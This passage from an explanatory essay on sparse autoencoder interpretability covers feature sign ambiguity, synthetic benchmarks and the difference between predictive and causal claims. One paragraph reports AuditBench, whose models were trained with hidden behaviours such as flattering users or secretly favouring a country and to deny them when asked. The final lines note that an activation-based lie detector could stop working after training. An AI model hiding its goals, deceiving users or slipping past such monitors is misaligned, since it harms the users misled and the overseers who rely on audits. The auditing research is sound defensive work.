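Some of these cases arise because the network represents two concepts as opposite directions. Suppose regret is +1 and pride is −1 along the same line, and an SAE feature points toward +1. If researchers ignore the sign, the feature matches both concepts perfectly. But SAE activations can't be negative, so the feature is active for regret and inactive for pride. Subtracting the feature's direction can still push the network toward pride. For five such pairs, Bal found that removing the feature had no effect while steering with it had a strong and specific effect, so a researcher who ran only one of these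 tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The experiment tests whether an SAE finds known directions. It can't test whether a language model names them correctly, because the planted features have numbers instead of meanings. Chanin's artificial features in SynthSAEBench have the same limit. They can be used to check several SAE benchmarks but not label scores, which require real text. Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts written by hand. Only seven had a close match, and one of those was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

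In larger tests, researchers plant behaviors in full language models. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and to deny them when asked. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped an automated investigator, but the investigator did best with tools that only send prompts and read the answers. How researchers had planted a behavior strongly affected how easy it was to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that success on planted behaviors may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

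### Uses that need no causal claim

Someone who uses features to find patterns in text can reply that none of these tests matter. Dai and colleagues used an SAE to learn what people posted about on a ChatGPT forum, so it made no difference whether a language model uses the same topics. The same is true of features that predict clicks on headlines. To test whether surprise causes clicks, a researcher would change the headlines that readers see, because the question is about how readers behave.

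The reply is sound as long as the conclusions are only about the text. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between the claims that a feature predicts sentiment, that it is useful for changing the sentiment of a model's output, and that the model uses it to make its own sentiment judgments. The first claim requires success on new texts and a comparison with simpler methods. The second requires that using the feature produce the intended change without too many side effects, which is possible even if the usual explanation of how the feature works is wrong. Only the third requires evidence about what the unedited model does.

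Passing the first test does not justify using a label in a statement of the third kind, which is a causal claim. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request while a feature labeled "fraud" is active, and a developer reports that the model refused because it recognized fraud. The feature could also be active if the model had refused because of a single word in the prompt. Replacing the feature's value with its value on a similar harmless request would help test the developer's explanation.

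A lie detector that only reads activations doesn't need the third claim either. But it has to keep working when the model changes, and further training could break the link between lying and the activations it reads without making the model more honest.
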